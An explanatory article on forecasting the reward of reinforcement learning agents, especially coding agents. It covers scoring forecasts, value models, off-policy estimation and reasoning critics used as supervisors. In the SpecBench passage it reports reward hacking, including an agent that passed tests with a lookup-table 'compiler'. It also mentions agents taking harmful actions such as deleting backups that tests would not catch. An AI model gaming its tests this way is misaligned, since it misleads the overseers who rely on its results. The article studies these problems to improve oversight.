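# Forecasting the reward of a reinforcement learning agent

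## Agents, rewards and what a forecast predicts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, and a training procedure gives it a number, the reward, based on the outcome. The procedure then adjusts the agent so that it more often does what brought high rewards. Developers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots, and language models that solve mathematical problems or write software. Measuring the reward can take a long computation or careful human judgement, and the result may come too late to be useful, so researchers are interested in forecasting it. A second model, called the supervisor, watches or judges the agent and estimates how much reward it will get. A person can also do this, and some authors call either one an "overseer".

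### A coding agent

A language model trained to repair software, for example, receives a written description of a bug together with the project's code. It can open files, edit them and run commands, and when it stops, its edits form a patch. A grader then runs a set of hidden tests on the patched code. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe for training software agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) defines the two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code because of the bug and should pass once the agent has fixed it. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code, and they catch a patch that breaks something else.

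The agent chooses its actions by a policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from the history so far (every past action and observation) to a probability for each possible next action. Since the policy deals in probabilities, the same agent can fix a bug on Monday and fail on it on Tuesday. Write x for the task, π for the policy and o₁ to oₘ for the results of the m tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward of one run is then

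R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

and the expected reward on task x is the average of R over all the runs that π might produce. As R is always 0 or 1, that average is simply the probability that the patch passes everything. An agent that would fix a certain bug in nine runs out of ten has an expected reward of 0.9 on it, although no single run ever earns 0.9. Even an ideal forecast made before the run will therefore miss: it should be 0.9, and the reward will be 1 or 0.

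The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, sometimes with later rewards counted less. In a video game, where points arrive all the time, return and reward are quite different things. The coding agent gets one reward, at the end, so for this agent they coincide. (A value function gives the expected return of a policy from each situation it might be in.)

The meaning of a forecast depends on how the designers set the reward. Xu and colleagues also trained agents on the raw fraction of tests passed, which seems to credit partial work more fairly, but training soon collapsed. Under that reward, a forecast of 0.9 would mean that nine tests in ten will pass. This could be true even of a patch that fixes nothing, because for most bugs the pass-to-pass tests far outnumber the others.

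### Forecast, reward and intended value

Three quantities need to be kept separate. F is the forecast, the number the supervisor assigns to a run. For the coding agent, it is a probability. R is the reward the grader gives. U is the intended value, meaning how good the patch is by the standard the tests were meant to measure, such as whether the project's maintainers would want it. The forecast error is F − R, which does not include U.

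U is the hardest of the three to measure. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the things that a reward function has to combine into one number, and a pass-or-fail test suite mostly covers correctness. So R can be high while U is low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for real bugs without knowing who or what had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug. The maintainers' judgments were also imperfect, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had in fact merged. After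 METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so the gap may be different for newer agents.

The gap can be much wider on larger jobs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole programs, up to an operating system kernel. The agents could run the tests that scored them, but the researchers held back a second suite that combined the same features as ordinary use would. For a database, the visible tests check each type of query separately and the held-out tests put several into one query. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. The shortfall on the held-out suite, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase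 in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole shortfall reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is given. That use of the term is too broad, because an ordinary bug can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) treats this pattern as insufficient evidence of reward hacking for that reason.

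R can also be low while U is high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so a correct patch scores 0. Others check so little that an incomplete patch scores 1. To forecast R well on such tasks, a supervisor has to predict the tests' faults as well as the agent's.

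### When the supervisor makes the forecast

There are four moments at which a supervisor can forecast, and the material available to it grows from one to the next.

- Before training, the agent does not yet exist. The supervisor has the plan: the tasks, the reward, the training method and perhaps the results of earlier agents.
- Before a run, it has the task and possibly the agent's record. The model that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, built takes a list of earlier tasks, each marked as a success or a failure, together with a new task, and returns a probability of success. When the agent improves, the list changes and the forecasting model does not need retraining.
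- During a run, it also has the transcript so far. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for forecasts after 25%, 50% and 75% of a coding agent's steps.
- After the run but before grading, it has the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues gave the supervisor the patch and the patched code, with read-only access so that it could not look at test results.

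In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was another copy of the model that did the coding, so differences between the forecasts come from the information and instructions, not from a difference in ability.

A supervisor may also have access to the agent's internals, the numbers that pass through its network as it runs. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on these numbers, taken after a model had read a problem but before it wrote anything. The probes predicted success on mathematics and coding problems better than the length or wording of the question did, but they became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, the probe's score fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, where 0.5 is chance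 and 1 is perfect, while the model's own success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at the highest setting, so at least some of the signal remained in a form the linear probe could not use.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the supervisor forecasts a reward of 0.8 for each of ten coding tasks, and the agent passes five. The average reward is 0.5, so the mean error is an overestimate of 0.3. This is the easiest measure to interpret but also the easiest to do well on with bad forecasts, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A supervisor that forecast 0 for all five passes and 1 for all five failures would have a mean error of zero.

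The Brier score avoids this by squaring each error before averaging. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. In the example, each pass contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which gives an average of 0.34. A supervisor that forecast 0.5 every time, without looking at anything, would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

Calibration is how closely forecasts match the rate of success. For example, about 70% of the runs forecast at 70% should succeed. To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar values and find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of runs that succeeded. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, is the expected calibration error. Discrimination is whether successes get higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating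 characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half.

For the same ten tasks, four supervisors would score as follows.

| Forecasts | Mean error | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | +0.3 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
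| 0.9 for the passes, 0.7 for the failures | +0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 for the passes, 0.4 for the failures | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between patches. The supervisor in the third row perfectly separates good patches from bad ones, yet its Brier score only equals that of the constant forecast because all its forecasts are too high. Subtracting 0.3 from each of them gives the last row. That supervisor is still badly calibrated, but it is now underconfident, since every patch it rated at 0.6 succeeded.

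A change that improves one measure may do nothing for another. Kaddour and colleagues told supervisors to look for bugs instead of asking them whether a patch was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, forecasts fell almost equally for good patches (by 0.11) and bad ones (by 0.12). Calibration error improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Rescaling the original forecasts to match the observed success rates instead reduced calibration error to 0.01. With Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts fell by 0.08 on good patches and 0.16 on bad ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This looks like a real gain in discrimination, but with only 100 tasks it could be chance.

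AUROC can also mislead, because a forecaster can score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs from the Django web framework. An agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing one in nine attempts and the other in only one. A supervisor that never looks at a run could forecast 0.9 for every attempt at the easy bug and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one. Of the 100 ways to pair a success with a failure, the success has the higher forecast in 81, the two tie in 18, and the order is wrong in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. The forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. Within either bug, however, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the supervisor cannot tell which attempts will fail. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues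 studied, more than 99.93% of success-failure pairs came from different tasks or agents, so a high AUROC there may reflect little except knowledge of which tasks are hard. Such knowledge is useful for deciding where to spend computing time, but a supervisor needs to discriminate between runs at the same task if it is to stop the ones that have gone wrong.

### What the forecasts are for

The oldest use discussed here is training an agent when reward is hard to observe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed a framework for this called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing on an earlier informal essay by co-author Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of runs or time steps, but its performance on all of them counts. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible by also using the runs where the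 reward is hidden. Learning only from the other runs would be very slow. One way to use the hidden-reward runs is to train a model to predict reward from what happened in a run, then use its estimates in place of the missing rewards, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. In an active version, the agent can request the true reward for the runs it would learn most from.

Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an office-cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it almost as well with less effort. It would also have to learn when these substitutes stop working. Amodei and colleagues expected that the robot would also have a reason not to sweep a mess under the rug, because doing so would spoil an easily obtained signal it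 needs for learning. This depends on the true inspections being reliable, however rare they are. They suggested starting with experiments on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with reward on a random 10% of episodes. The Future of Life Institute described a workshop paper by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, from the same year, as the first tractable algorithm for the problem.

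The idea has since returned for language models, where verified answers are hard to obtain. *TraPO* (2025) came close to fully supervised training with 10% of the labels, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surpassed it with the same share. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took up the active version and showed why some true rewards are necessary. Without verified answers, a model can answer each question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, because training rewarded wrong majority answers and so made them more common. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training stayed stable. Their method uses small classifiers to estimate which majority answers are trustworthy. It obtains true answers for a fifth of the questions, chosen from the doubtful ones where an error would distort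 training most, and discards the other doubtful ones. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 32.0 without true answers, 37.1 with this method and 41.1 with true answers for every question.

A forecast can also be used to check an action before the agent takes it. Amodei and colleagues considered having people approve risky actions, but noted that an agent may take too many actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to review. A supervisor that could forecast the result of each proposed action might allow the harmless ones and refer the rest to a person. For the coding agent, the supervisor would have to forecast U rather than R, because deleting the project's backups need not make any hidden test fail.

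Forecasts can also help developers decide whether to release an agent. Leike and colleagues argue that developers need to provide evidence that an agent is sufficiently aligned before users can trust it, and OpenAI states that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions. But benchmarks only cover tasks that someone has graded, and users will give the agent other tasks. A forecast for those tasks can be useful even if it ranks individual runs poorly, as long as its mean error is small on the kinds of work users bring.

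## Estimating the expected return of a known agent

An agent is easiest to forecast when the supervisor can run it many times or has a long log of its past runs. The supervisor can then estimate the agent's value function by averaging the results of complete runs, learning from the change between one step and the next, or reweighting the runs of a different agent. It can also train a value model, a network that can estimate the value of situations the agent has not been in before.

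### Value depends on the agent

In symbols, the value function of a policy π is

Vπ(s) = E[G | s, π]

where s is the situation, G is the return from that point on, and E is the average over everything that chance could bring. For the coding agent, s is the task plus the transcript so far, and the value is its chance of success from there.

Suppose that repairing a bug takes two steps, finding the fault and writing the fix, and that the reward is 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes the first step with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8 has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the start. Another agent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, has an expected return of about 0.94 on the same bug. Even a supervisor who knew everything about the bug could not tell how likely a repair is without knowing which agent will attempt it. Training also changes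 the policy, so a value model that was accurate at the start of training may be inaccurate by the end.

The value also changes during a run. If the first agent finds the fault, its value rises from 0.72 to 0.8; otherwise it drops to 0. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, the value at the start. In general, the value of a situation equals the expected reward on the next step plus the expected value of the situation that follows. This rule, known as the Bellman equation, makes it possible to learn from one step at a time.

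### Complete runs and single steps

The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to start the agent in the same situation many times, let every run finish, and average the returns. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and it requires no knowledge of how the agent makes its choices. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success probability of p, the standard error of an average over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the agent with a value of 0.72, the standard error is 0.11 after 16 runs and 0.045 after 100. Halving the error always takes four times as many runs, which is slow if each run lasts for hours.

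Developers of language models already estimate expected reward by averaging a small number of attempts. In the popular training method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the agent answers each question several times, and the average reward is used as the estimate of the question's value. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calculates the standard error of this estimate for a question that the agent gets right half the time. If each answer is compared with the average of the others, the standard error is 0.19 for a group of eight answers and 0.13 for a group of sixteen. The average also applies to the whole answer, so it does not show where a failed answer went wrong. Even so, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes methods without a value model as the practical default for language models, partly because a full-sized value model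 uses so much memory.

A value model, or critic, uses one set of runs to estimate the expected return in many situations. In the Monte Carlo version, researchers train it on pairs of a situation and the return that followed. Each return is an unbiased but noisy sample of the true value. If the true value is 0.72 and the return is binary, the training target is still either 0 or 1. The model has to average over similar situations because long transcripts are almost never identical.

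Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end of the run. Suppose the estimate for the current situation is 0.5. The agent takes a step, gets no reward, and arrives in a situation with an estimate of 0.8. The method moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one. With a step size of 0.1,

new estimate = 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53

or in general

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

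where α is the step size, r is the reward on this step, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount, which is 1 if later rewards count in full.

A Monte Carlo update with the same step size would come only at the end of the run, and it would give 0.55 after a success or 0.45 after a failure. If the true value of the second situation is 0.8, these updates average 0.53, the same as the temporal-difference update, though individual updates vary around that average. If the true value is only 0.4, the Monte Carlo updates average 0.49, but temporal-difference learning still gives 0.53 because the error in the second situation's estimate carries over to the first. Monte Carlo therefore has high variance but no bias, while temporal-difference learning has low variance but is biased until the later estimates are right.

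A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, blends the two. At 0 it gives the one-step update above, and at 1 it gives Monte Carlo. In between, the final reward loses a fraction 1 − λ of its weight for every step between it and the situation being updated. This matters for language models, where a step is usually one token (a word or part of a word) and an answer has thousands. At λ = 0.95, a common choice in older work, the weight of the final reward drops below 1% within 90 tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888 for answers of up to 8,192 tokens, which leaves about 40% of the weight at the first token. When they used this value to assign credit for each token, the agent earned more reward than with λ = 1. They ran each setting only twice, but the result suggests that researchers who compared only 0.95 and 1 missed useful values in between.

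### Using another agent's runs

Sometimes the available runs come from a different agent than the one being evaluated. A company may have logs from last month's coding agent and want to know how well the new version would do before using it on real code. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from another policy's runs. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) give medicine and public policy as examples of areas where trying out a new policy can be risky or unethical.

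One approach is to fit a model of the environment to the logs and evaluate the new agent inside that model. The estimate has low variance, but it is biased if the model is too simple for the real environment. Jiang and Li note that the size of this bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

The other approach is importance weighting. Suppose a coding agent has one choice, whether to run the project's own tests before it submits a patch. The old agent runs them half the time and the new agent 90% of the time. Runs with the tests succeed 80% of the time and runs without them 20%. The old agent's expected reward is therefore 0.5, and the new agent's is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The supervisor can calculate the new agent's expected reward from the old agent's logs by weighting each run. The weight is the new agent's probability of making the choice in that run divided by the old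 agent's, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for runs with the tests and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for runs without them. The weighted average reward is then 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For a longer run, the weight is the product, over all the agent's choices, of the new agent's probability of making that choice divided by the old agent's. The environment's response probabilities are the same for both agents and cancel out, so the supervisor does not need to know them, but it does need both agents' action probabilities. The old agent must also have had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. If the new agent uses a tool that the old one never used, the logs contain no runs with that tool to reweight.

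The weights vary much more widely as runs get longer. Suppose each run consists of 20 choices between two options, and the new agent picks its preferred option with probability 0.9 each time, while the old agent picks that option with probability 0.5. A run in which the old agent always picked the new agent's preferred option has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. The old agent produces such a run about once in a million attempts, although these runs make up 12% of the new agent's runs. A typical logged run matches the new agent's preferences on 10 of the 20 choices and has a weight of about 0.00004. Almost all logged runs therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on whether the log happens to include a few close matches. Even if every run earned a reward of 1, the supervisor would need about two million runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

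*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the length of the run. The problem is extreme for language models because every token is a choice. If each token in a 10,000-token run is 0.1% more likely under the new model than under the old one, the run's weight is about 22,000.

Several partial remedies exist, but most do little for the coding agent. Step-wise weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the moment it arrives. This helps when rewards come throughout the run, but the coding agent gets its only reward at the end, so its estimate doesn't change. Even with earlier rewards, step-wise weighting doesn't always reduce the variance. In the two-step examples in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), it lowers the variance from 0.54 to 0.45 in one case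 and raises it from 0.12 to 0.24 in another. Dividing the estimate by the average weight in the log lowers the variance and introduces a small bias that shrinks with more data, but the few runs with large weights still determine the result. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead weights each situation by the ratio of how often the two agents visit it, which avoids the long product if many paths lead to the same situation. When the situation is the whole transcript, only one path leads to it, so the ratio is the same long product as before.

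### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a value model's estimate and uses the weighted runs only to correct it. In the example with one choice, suppose the value model puts the success rate at 0.7 with the check and 0.3 without it, while the true rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Its forecast for the new agent is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. In the old agent's logs, the success rate is 0.1 above the model's forecast for runs with the check and 0.1 below it for runs without. The weighted correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.74.

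For longer runs, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backward from the end:

estimate from s = V̂(s) + ρ × (r + estimate from s′ − Q̂(s, a))

Here V̂(s) is the value model's estimate for the situation s, Q̂(s, a) is its estimate after the agent takes action a, and ρ is the ratio of the two agents' probabilities for that action. The formula leaves out discounting. If the value model is good, the part in brackets is small, so a large weight distorts the estimate less.

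The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the supervisor has to estimate the weights too, the estimate converges to the correct value with more data if either the weights or the value model is correct. Convergence is no longer guaranteed if both are wrong. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) provides a version for runs without an end. If the action probabilities are known exactly, the estimate is unbiased even with a poor value model, provided that the model was fitted on separate data.

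Jiang and Li tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They estimated the returns of new policies using data from 5,000 runs of 100 steps each by an agent that acted at random. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than importance weighting in all four of their comparisons. On a sailing problem, dividing by the average weight did as well as the doubly robust estimate in two of the four comparisons. They also used the estimates to decide whether to replace the random policy with a new one, and the doubly robust estimate allowed larger improvements. When the new policies were chosen to be bad, it was about as safe as importance weighting.

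If the environment itself is unpredictable, the method still needs more runs as the runs get longer. Even a perfect value model predicts only the average result of each action, not the result in a particular run, and the weights multiply the remaining error. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can avoid this if the situation is defined as the entire history and nothing is known in advance about how the environment behaves. For example, if a coin toss decides the result after the 20 choices above, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500,000 runs even with a perfect value model. The supervisor can use fewer runs if it makes assumptions about the environment, but then the estimate's accuracy depends on those assumptions.

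For long runs, then, the realistic option is often to accept some bias and rely on a trained value model.

### A critic that reasons before it forecasts

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) tests whether a value model becomes more accurate if it reasons in words first. The usual critic is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it reads a transcript and produces one number in a single pass. The paper's generative critic can still write text. Its prompt contains a mathematics problem, the agent's partial solution, and the agent's size and recent average success rate (for example, 8 billion parameters and 0.29). The prompt instructs the critic to assess the difficulty, infer the agent's ability from its work so far, and look for progress, errors and confusion. The critic ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability.

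The agent was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and it did not change while the critic was trained. The main critic started from the same model and was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written about partial solutions to 12,800 problems. It then made its own forecasts and was trained on them by reinforcement learning. For a forecast v and an actual reward R, the critic's own reward was 1 − (R − v)², which on average is highest when v is the true probability of success.

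For the test, the researchers cut the agent's solutions to 1,024 other problems into 14,190 partial solutions. They had the agent continue each one 16 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts.

| Forecaster | Not told about the agent | Told its size and success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base without training | 0.308 | 0.299 |
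| GPT-5 without training | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after the first stage | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after both stages | 0.058 | 0.051 |

The untrained 8B model did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, whose error could not exceed 0.25. GPT-5 did much better, but even when it was told about the agent, its error was two and a half times that of the trained 8B critic. Sixteen continuations give only an estimate of the true value, which adds up to 0.016 to every figure in the table. That is a substantial part of 0.051 but does not explain the gap.

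GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the agent it was evaluating, but Shan and colleagues conclude that it lacked information about this particular agent, such as whether an 8B model that has made a certain mistake will later detect it. The results partly support this, since two facts about the agent cut GPT-5's error by a fifth. Some of the remaining error, though, could come from forecasts that were consistently too high or too low. Rescaling removed nearly all the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, and might have helped here too. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5 without training.

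Most of the improvement over GPT-5 seems to come from training on the agent's results, and less from reasoning. On problems of this kind, an ordinary one-pass critic trained on the same agent had an error of 0.067, about half of GPT-5's, and the generative critic had an error of 0.053. The two kinds of critic differed more clearly when Shan and colleagues varied their size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training each size ten times with different random seeds. The one-pass critics had about the same error at every size, and it varied a lot from seed to seed. The generative critics had a lower error at every size, were more accurate at larger sizes, and varied much less between seeds.

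A critic with a low average error might still be poor at choosing between two ways to continue the same solution. To test this, the researchers took 1,024 problems with eight candidate next passages each, and estimated the true value of every candidate from 32 continuations. The table shows how often the candidate each critic rated highest was the best one.

| Candidates | Picking at random | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
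|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The generative critic was better each time, but with eight candidates it still missed the best one in two cases out of three. Some of those misses probably mattered little, because several candidates can be almost equally good and 32 continuations are not always enough to identify the best one. The one-pass critic does 1.2 times as well as chance with two candidates and 1.6 times as well with eight, which does not quite fit Shan and colleagues' claim that it falls quickly toward chance as the number of candidates grows.

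The last test measured the effect of distribution shift. Neither critic had any further training, and the agent stayed the same, but the problems became less and less like those in training.

| Problems | Shift | One-pass error | Generative error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (the training source) | none | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH 500 (easier mathematics) | mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
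| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | high | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. The errors do not rise steadily with the shift, and they are lower on AIME and GPQA than on the familiar problems. One likely reason is that an agent that fails nearly every hard problem is easy to forecast, since a forecast close to 0 is nearly always right. Comparing critics within a row is therefore more informative than comparing rows. The AIME result comes from only 30 problems, although the agent attempted each one 30 times.

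Shan and colleagues then used the generative critic to train the agent. The agent's average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9, compared with 50.9 with a one-pass critic and 50.0 with GRPO, each averaged over three runs. The gain is small and uncertain, since they report only one run with the generative critic and the best run with a one-pass critic reached 51.2. They estimate that the whole procedure took more than twice the computation of training with a one-pass critic and four and a half times that of GRPO.

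### Can one pass be enough?

Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions may need more steps of computation than a one-pass critic provides, and that more training data cannot fix this. Their argument combines two theorems, an unproven conjecture and the experiments above.

The first theorem limits what a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute in one pass. Information goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this restricts such a network to a class of problems called TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, as long as the number of gates does not grow too fast with the input. *Transformers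 in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than real systems use.

The second theorem, from Feng and Zhong's *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), covers tasks in which acting well is easy but forecasting the reward is hard. (Zhong is also an author of the generative critic study.) In one of them, the agent receives the diagram of a logic circuit, works out one gate per step, and gets a reward if the final gate outputs 1. The best policy is to pick any gate whose inputs are already known. But forecasting the reward from the start requires computing the circuit's final output, which can depend on a long chain of gates. Feng and Zhong proved that computing this value is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial)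 number of steps.

The conjecture is that TC⁰ and P are different classes, which would mean that some step-by-step computations cannot be done in a fixed number of layers. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the value function of the circuit task for circuits of every size. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each new token can build on the earlier ones. Shan and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can solve every problem in P this way if it can write enough steps.

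Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem does not imply that one-pass critics forecast ordinary agents poorly. It concerns computing the value exactly in every case, while a useful critic can be approximate and sometimes wrong. It covers tasks that Feng and Zhong constructed for the purpose, and they say that their ranking of difficulty does not hold for all tasks. It also concerns the value of the best possible policy. A weak agent's value function may be easier to compute, for instance if the agent nearly always fails, or harder, if its mistakes follow no simple pattern. Finally, the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs of a given length, a larger model with more layers can still do better, so the theorem does not imply the flat results from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The generative critic does not meet the conditions of the positive result either,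 because it could write at most 1,024 tokens, however long the partial solution was.

The experiments are better evidence about practice, but they do not show that a lack of computation is the cause. Feng and Zhong fitted small networks to data from four simulated robots, and in every case the value function was harder to approximate than the policy. This fits their theory but could have other causes. Shan and colleagues' flat scaling curve could also come from how the one-pass critics learn. *Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the output layer and training loss of a one-pass critic. The usual critic outputs a number and learns to reduce its squared error. The new one divides the range of possible returns into 101 intervals, learns to give most probability to those near the actual return, and outputs the probability-weighted average. On partial solutions to AIME problems, its Brier score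 was 19.4% better than the usual critic's. Reasoning produced about the same gain on familiar problems in Shan and colleagues' study, although the agents and problems were different. The improvement was largest where the agent would probably fail, because there the usual critic greatly overestimated its chance of success.

Other results suggest that computation does matter on some tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues gave one-pass critics information that the agent did not have, such as the correct answer. These critics accounted for more of the variation in returns than critics without that information in every environment tested. The difference was largest on Sudoku, where the agent filled in one cell at a time and the better-informed critic could see the completed grid. If a puzzle has only one solution, the critic could in principle work out the completed grid from the puzzle, so seeing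 the grid only saves it from having to solve the puzzle. The large difference on Sudoku is therefore consistent with the argument about computation, but it could also mean that solving Sudokus is hard to learn from a few thousand rewards, rather than impossible in one pass.

A critic can also get better information about the agent without more reasoning. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared a separate critic, as large as the agent and with all its parameters trained for the task, with a small estimator that read the agent's internal states. Both learned from the same runs and forecast the reward before the agent started to answer. The small estimator had the lower average error in 16 of 20 combinations of agent and dataset, and its forecasts correlated better with the results in 18.

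## Predicting reward on new tasks, for new agents and before training

A value model trained on one agent's runs goes out of date when the agent changes, and it may fail on tasks unlike those it learned from. One remedy is to give the model a description of the agent as input. Shan and colleagues' generative critic did this to a small degree, with a prompt that included the agent's size and recent success rate. A fuller description could be a record of the agent's past results or a set of measured abilities. Neither exists for an untrained agent, so forecasting before training also requires modeling how training will change the agent.

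### Describing an agent by its record

An ordinary value model stores what it has learned about the agent in its own parameters. V0, the forecasting model that Zhang and colleagues built, reads it from a record instead:

V(x, C) ≈ P(success on task x, given the record C)

The record C contains 256 past tasks and their results. V0 has three parts. The first is a small language model that turns the text of each task into 1,024 numbers. Topic, wording and difficulty are mixed in these numbers, so the second part, the adapter, rearranges them into a fixed set of features, like the columns of a table. The third part is TabPFN, an existing network that predicts one column of a small table from the others. Its input is 256 rows with known results and one row for the new task, and it outputs a probability of success on the new task in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter.

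The training data came from reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems, starting from three open-weight models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of each model at regular intervals, about 247 copies per model, and treated every copy as a separate agent. They measured how well a copy did on a problem by having it try ten times.

A forecaster trained this way can take a shortcut, which is to judge the agent's general strength from its record and ignore the task. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of the problems, a weak one solves 20%, and each supplies half of the training examples. Forecasting 0.8 for everything the strong agent tries and 0.2 for everything the weak one tries gives perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.80 over all the examples. The usual training loss for probabilities, cross-entropy, also improves, from 1 bit per example for a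 constant forecast of 0.5 to 0.72 bits. But within either agent the AUROC is 0.5, because the forecaster cannot tell which problems that agent will solve. Zhang and colleagues write the two kinds of information as

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

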